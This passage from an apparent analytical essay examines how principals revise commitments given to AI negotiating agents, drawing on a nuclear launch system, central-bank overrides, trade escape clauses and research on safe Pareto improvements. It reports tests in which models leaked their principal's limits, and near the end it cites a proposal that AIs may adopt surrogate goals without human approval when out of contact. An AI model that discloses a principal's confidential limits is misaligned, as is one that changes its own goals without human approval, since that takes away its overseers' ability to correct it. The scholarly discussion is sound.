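But Liu's results suggest that the agent itself might reveal a revision to a supplier. The 17 models Liu tested revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. A supplier who hears one limit on Monday and a different one on Tuesday could tell that it had changed. Liu tested freely downloadable models with little or no extended reasoning, and the best commercial systems may well reveal limits less often.

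A supplier can sometimes tell from an agent's offers that the buyer has changed its limit, even if the agent doesn't disclose the change. But a buyer with thousands of small, confidential contracts could correct a bad limit in one negotiation without much risk to its reputation with other suppliers.

### When the vendor replaces the model

If a company rents its AI negotiator, the provider may also change the model without being asked. In 2026 the leading AI developers were releasing new models every few months, and sometimes every few weeks. The nine models in Liang and Xu's study, last updated in July 2026, came from roughly three generations.

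At this pace of replacement, a year-long dispute could easily outlast the model in use when it began, so suppliers may well see a change of model as routine. A buyer that wants to avoid changing its stance by accident could copy its limits into the new model's instructions and test it before the next session, but the new model may still bargain differently within those limits.

Replacing a model can cause problems that have nothing to do with rivals. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested because they had grown attached to the old model's manner or had built their work around it. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

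OpenAI gave way quickly and publicly over GPT-4o because its customers were unhappy. No rival had been bargaining with the model, so OpenAI wasn't protecting a reputation for resolve. Pressure from users could also keep an outdated AI negotiator in service. Purchasing staff who had spent months learning to instruct one model might resist a new one, and an observer could wrongly assume that the company was standing firm.

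### Why governments keep a person in the launch decision

If commitment were all that mattered, nuclear powers would have strong reasons to automate retaliation fully. The Soviet Union came close in the mid-1980s, when it brought into service Perimeter, a system Western writers often call the Dead Hand.

Soviet leaders could switch on the Perimeter system in a crisis. It would then monitor the country for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a protected bunker. They could then fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Designers had considered a version without officers, but the system that went into service still needed them to fire the rockets.

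The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if the aim was to frighten an enemy. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later said it was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait when a warning of attack might be false. On his account, the automatic parts of Perimeter gave them more time to change their minds.

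Other nuclear powers have publicly promised to keep people in control. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

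Some survey experiments suggest that people find an automated threat more believable, so these governments may have given up a bargaining advantage. Presumably they cared more about avoiding an accidental war. Their promises fit the view that states often prefer to keep the power to revise a commitment, at least where a mistake would be catastrophic.

I wouldn't put too much weight on these promises. A government that never planned to automate its launch decision gives up nothing by making them, and outsiders have no good way to check them. They also don't show that a government would use its power to revise an AI's commitments in a crisis.

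### Why a shortage of public cases would prove little

None of these organisations changed, or refused to change, an AI negotiator's position while a rival waited. GE relied on people, and Perimeter was a system for retaliation rather than negotiation. Zalando's managers corrected an algorithm that dealt with shoppers, and OpenAI answered to its customers.

An exact match would be easy to miss. A company that changes its agent's limit during a dispute has strong reasons not to disclose it. Its rival may have signed a confidentiality clause, or may not want its other customers to know that it can be pressured for a while before it wins. A government negotiating over tariffs could classify all its records of the talks.

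Suppose companies get into 2,000 standoffs a year that involve an AI negotiator, and one revision in a thousand becomes public. If companies revised the AI's commitments in 30% of standoffs, we would expect 0.6 public cases a year and a 55% chance of seeing none. If they did so in only 3%, the chance of seeing none would be 94%. A year with no public cases is therefore weak evidence that revision is rare, because it is only about 1.7 times as likely at the 3% rate as at the 30% rate.

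Decisions *not* to revise are even harder to observe, because they produce no new offer. A researcher would need to see the discussion in which a manager considered changing the limit and decided against it. The public learned what Moore had said to the union only because GE's opponents filed charges and an examiner took evidence between 1961 and 1963.

AI negotiators could make it easier to investigate whether a negotiating limit changed during a standoff. The company that runs one can keep timestamped copies of every version of its instructions and a transcript of every offer. A court that obtained those records could see whether the limit changed, but it would still need the managers' messages to find out why.

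## Ways to revise a commitment without appearing to yield

When the shipping line raises its agent's limit from $40 to $46, it moves closer to the port's position and also changes the port's opinion of how firm the line is. The line wants to move closer without changing that opinion. Negotiators have long looked for ways to do this, and researchers have recently proposed some that only AI systems could use.

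### Finding an excuse the rival accepts

Schelling thought that the best excuse for a concession is a new reading of the original commitment that allows the concession. He called this tactic casuistry. The new reading has to persuade the rival.

A commitment is easiest to revise without appearing to yield when it rests on a principle. A union that insists on exactly $2.07½ an hour can't easily explain why $2.02¼ would be unacceptable, but it can insist that wages follow the cost of living and then redo the calculation. The shipping line could tie its limit to a published index of dock wages. If the index rose, the line could pay $46 and still have kept its word, which the port could check by looking up the index. The line would lose little bargaining power as long as the port couldn't influence the index. But the index might not rise when the line needs it to.

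The rival can also supply the excuse. Schelling noted that a negotiator can argue that an opponent was never really committed, or that a word in the commitment is ambiguous. This normally hurts the opponent, but it helps one that has already decided to give some ground. For example, the port could charge $40 for handling and a separate $6 for a reserved berth, so the line's agent still pays no more than $40 for handling.

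The port would then have to avoid boasting that it had beaten the limit. Schelling advised limiting your own reward from an opponent's concession, because the opponent won't concede if you stand to gain too much. The shipping line still loses some bargaining power, since the next port can invent a berth charge too.

### Blaming the software

A state or firm can conveniently attribute a change in its AI negotiator's commitments to a fault, a safety finding or a scheduled update. In survey experiments, the public was more forgiving of leaders who backed down if they cited new information, but a rival has more reason than the public to doubt such an explanation.

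In the earlier example, 10 of 100 firm lines and 60 of 100 flexible ones changed their agents, so a port that saw a change was only 14% sure that the line was firm. Now suppose that all 70 lines blame a software fault, and that the fault is real for all 10 firm lines but only 10 of the 60 flexible ones. The port is still only 14% sure. An excuse that any line can make doesn't change the port's estimate, because lines that are simply giving in make it too.

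An outside inspector could change this. If the inspector confirms every real fault and rejects nine in ten false claims, 10 firm lines and 15 flexible ones will have confirmed claims. The port's belief that a line with a confirmed claim is firm then falls only to 40%.

The inspector needs evidence of what the line intended, so the line could give an outsider a sealed, dated copy of its intended limit before the talks begin. If the limit in that copy is $46, the agent's $40 was clearly a mistake. The line keeps its reputation for honesty, but the port learns the number a negotiator most wants to hide, and other ports may find out too.

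A safety finding is more believable if acting on it hurts the company that reports it. If a shipping line withdraws its agent from all two hundred ports until engineers have fixed it, the problem is probably real, but it probably isn't if the line withdraws the agent only from the port where talks have stalled. Ports can check where the agent has been withdrawn without reading any code, though the line has to disrupt its other negotiations to convince them.

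If the line changes its limit in a scheduled update, the port needs to see only that the line published the date before the dispute. Publishing the date in advance stops the line from timing an update to disguise a concession. But a port that expects softer terms after the update can wait for it. A scheduled update also gives a reason for changing the software but not for changing the limit.

### Paying to overrule a central bank

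A principal can announce an escape clause before a dispute instead of finding an excuse during it. Economists have studied such clauses closely in monetary policy, where governments promise low inflation and are then tempted to break the promise.

Once unions and employers have agreed on wages, a burst of inflation can create some extra jobs. Unions expect the government to try this, so they ask for higher wages from the start, and the country gets the inflation without the jobs. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. But such a banker may keep inflation too low in a deep recession.

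In a 1992 model by the economist Susanne Lohmann, the government can overrule the banker but suffers a penalty for doing so. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the banker prefers 2% inflation, and the damage to the government is the square of the gap, in percentage points, between the inflation it wants and the inflation it gets.

| Cost of overruling the banker | Inflation in an ordinary year, when the government wants 3.5% | Inflation in a deep recession, when the government wants 6% |
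|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% |
| 25 | 2% | 2% |

In the middle row, 2% inflation in an ordinary year does damage of 1.5², or 2.25, to the government. Overruling the banker would do damage of 4, so the government leaves him alone, and unions can trust the promise. In the recession, 2% inflation would do damage of 16, and the government would overrule him. The banker foresees this and raises inflation to 4%, which lowers the damage to 4, so the government gains nothing by overruling him.

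If the cost is only 1, the banker has to give way even in ordinary years, and unions stop believing that inflation will stay low. If it is 25, he doesn't give way even in the recession. The cost has to be larger than the temptation in an ordinary year and smaller than the damage in a real emergency.

A shipping line could design its agent to behave like this banker, conceding just enough to keep managers from overriding it. The port would need to be able to recognise an emergency and have some idea of what an override would cost the line. The line would lose bargaining power only in emergencies, but a port that can cause an emergency will do so. If a long queue of ships counts as an emergency, for example, the port can make ships wait. A storm or a jump in fuel prices is a safer condition because the port can't cause either.

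Australia has had such a power since 1945. According to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2024), no government has ever used its right to overrule the Reserve Bank. Desi Australia (2025) reports that governments sometimes considered using it, but each time one side backed off or the two compromised. It adds that using the power would probably cause serious political damage. Lohmann's model would predict this pattern, though a brief account of unnamed episodes can't show that the power caused the compromises.

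An independent review in 2023 recommended abolishing the power as a risk to the bank's independence. Steven Hamilton, a witness quoted by the Parliament of Australia, replied that an unused power could still matter in a national crisis or a serious disagreement. InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reports that the government kept the power in a deal to pass its other reforms.

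### Paying to suspend a trade agreement

Most trade agreements let a country suspend its promises for a while. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments want this. Two countries gain by keeping tariffs low, but neither can foresee how hard its own industries will press for protection, so governments want a clause that lets them raise a tariff temporarily if they pay a penalty.

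Let *B* be what the government would gain in a given year by raising the tariff, and *K* the largest penalty it would pay to stay in the agreement. If *B* is below *k*, the government keeps its promise. If *B* is at least *k*, and *k* is no more than *K*, it pays, raises the tariff and later returns to the agreement. If both *B* and *k* are above *K*, it abandons the agreement for good. With *K* at 10, the size of the penalty matters as follows:

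| Penalty *k* | Weak pressure (*B* = 3) | Moderate pressure (*B* = 7) | Severe pressure (*B* = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends |
| 5 | Keeps its promise | Suspends | Suspends |
| 12 | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise | Leaves for good |

The other country tolerates the suspension because it may need the clause itself one day. It only has to verify that the first country paid, which an international body can check. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) examines the problem that a government has private information about the political pressure it faces. Checking the payment avoids this problem, because nobody needs to measure the pressure if only a government under real pressure would choose to pay.

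Countries seem less likely to use an escape clause when doing so has worse consequences for them. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Countries used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They could instead accuse foreign firms of dumping, meaning selling at unfairly low prices, without owing compensation, and they did so more than 2,000 times after 1970. The talks that created the World Trade Organization made the main clause easier to use by banning retaliation for the first three years.

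Escape clauses that are too strict can also fail. Members of Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which linked national currencies, found it harder to adjust their rates over time, and Britain and Italy left in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner offer these cases as illustrations rather than tests. According to another study they cite, dumping complaints are popular because they are more likely to succeed, though Rosendorff and Milner think the cost of using the main escape clause is also a reason.

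The shipping line could copy the idea by announcing that it may raise its agent's limit during a dispute if it first pays $5 a container into a public fund. Ports could easily verify the payment. But they would also learn that the line will give way whenever doing so saves it more than $5, so the line would lose bargaining power in its costliest disputes. The penalty also wouldn't separate mistakes from failed bluffs. The line would save $9 whether it corrected a faulty limit or abandoned a deliberate one, so it would pay in either case.

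### Commitments that depend on the rival's

If AI systems can one day inspect each other's instructions, an agent could commit to cooperate only if its rival has made the same commitment. This solves problems where everyone agrees on what cooperation means, but it doesn't settle a price, because the two sides disagree about which deal is cooperative.

An agent could instead commit to a limit that gives way to a stronger one. The line's agent, for example, might hold at $40 unless it verifies that the port has locked itself at $46. The port would then lock itself at $46 and get its price, so the line would lose bargaining power by making its commitment conditional. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, points out that AIs may foresee this and prefer unconditional commitments, even at the risk of a clash. To rely on a conditional commitment, a rival must also verify what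 an agent *would* do in situations that haven't happened, which is much harder than checking what it did.

### Keeping the demands and softening the conflict

Some researchers therefore keep the demands as they are and change what happens when those demands conflict. They call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, whatever its original strategy was.

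*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that want the same desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission of experts. If both commissions send an army to claim the desert, they go to war and each country loses 3. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send a leader without an army, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, but if the leaders clash, each country gains 1.

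Each instruction must be public, binding, and conditional on the other country giving the same one. Otherwise one country could send its army against an undefended rival. Each side must also verify that the other's commission really fears the harmless clash, because a commission that secretly didn't mind it could demand the desert every time.

The improvement can also be a separate layer added to an agent's ordinary strategy, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls renegotiation. Each agent first makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and both agents have the second layer, each proposes a less damaging outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI demands half the say over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With the second layer, neither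 changes its demand, but if they fail to agree, they fight for control without the device.

### A simulated standoff at the port

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe two parties who agree to hold a lottery for territory instead of fighting over it. Each side's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war.

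The port dispute could work the same way. Suppose both sides think a real standoff would end with the line paying $46 in 60% of cases and the port accepting $40 in the rest, and that waiting would cost each of them $3 a container. They could draw lots with those odds and unload the ships today.

| | Real standoff | Draw with the same odds |
|---|---|---|
| Line's average gain per container | $14.40 | $17.40 |
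| Port's average gain per container | $9.60 | $12.60 |

The line's agent asks for $40 throughout. If the line loses the draw, it pays $46 under a procedure it accepted in advance, so observers can infer little from the payment about whether the line would have given in.

But the draw could change what each side will accept. To avoid a real standoff, the line would pay up to $46.60 and the port would accept as little as $40.60. If they can use a cheap draw instead, the line won't pay more than $43.60 and the port won't take less. If the port would otherwise have settled for $42, the draw costs the line $1.60 a container, and the line should refuse to join.

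Joining must therefore not raise anyone's demands. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition. In the weaker one, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its rival had stayed out. In the stricter one, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the rival would stay out. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its rival joins, but only because it expects the rival to join. If it would have demanded 50% knowing that the rival would stay out, it meets the weaker version but not the stricter one. DiGiovanni thinks it is still unclear whether the stricter version is necessary.

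Either version is hard to verify, because the line would have to know what the port's agent would have done in a negotiation that never took place. The two sides also have a new dispute to settle, over the odds. A fair coin would give the line $18 and the port $12, which is also better for both than a standoff, so the line will argue for the coin and the port for 60%.

Macé and colleagues describe strategies that partly solve this by guaranteeing each side at least as much as it would get from the efficient deal it likes least. The guarantee requires the agents to commit independently, to find each other's commitments perfectly credible, and not to expect rivals to bargain harder in response. It could prevent a nuclear war that is worse for both sides than surrender. It doesn't help in the port dispute, where each side's worst efficient deal gives it nothing and even an impasse pays $6.

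### Promises that outsiders can check

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that don't require anyone to see inside an agent. They use promises that others can check afterwards from the parties' actions, so that courts or the fear of a bad reputation can enforce them. In their token game, each side writes a move on paper and both reveal them together. The two sides then carry out whatever they had agreed in advance for that pair of moves.

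Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example in which each side can press or give way:

| Moves | Original payoffs | Token payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both press | −9 each | −2 each |
| One presses, the other gives way | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both give way | 3 each | 4 each |

If each side expects the other to give way, each expects to get 5, and no deal can give them both that much. But both can accept the token game, because every payoff in it is half the original plus 2.5. Each side therefore has the same reasons to press or give way as before, and neither loses bargaining power.

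The extra value comes from an outcome the two sides would normally ignore, in which the first side gains 8 and the second gets nothing. Unless both press, they carry out that outcome, and the first side pays the second side 3 of its 8 if only the first pressed, 5 if only the second did, and 4 if neither did. If both press, they still have a real conflict with probability 5/12, and otherwise both give way. An outsider can verify all of this by checking the payments and the random draw.

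A token game of this kind can't resolve the port dispute. At $40 or $46, the two sides already divide the whole $30, so any change to either result that helps one side hurts the other. A rescaling that leaves those two results unchanged must also leave the impasse unchanged. In their latest work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having the parties sell an outside investor a contract that pays according to the token result. With such investors, improvements exist in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed.

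### Why early commitments can get in the way

An agent can join these schemes only if its existing commitments allow it. Suppose the line locks its agent into accepting $40 or nothing and ignoring any proposal about what happens if talks fail. The agent then can't agree to a draw, even one that would leave the line better off. DiGiovanni worries that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will hastily make commitments like this. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done.

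One proposed improvement is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a rival can threaten instead of the goal the AI's principal cares about. If the rival carries out the threat, the principal loses nothing it values. A developer might sensibly forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval, but then the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a conflict had cut it off from the people who could approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach anyone.

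If the line in the port dispute first proposes a draw on the tenth day of a standoff, the port may conclude that waiting has begun to hurt the line and hold out for $46. The proposal would then do much of the damage to the line's credibility that it was supposed to avoid. The line would do better to put the draw in its standard terms before any dispute begins, and to lock only its agent's price so that the agent can still negotiate over how to handle a failure.
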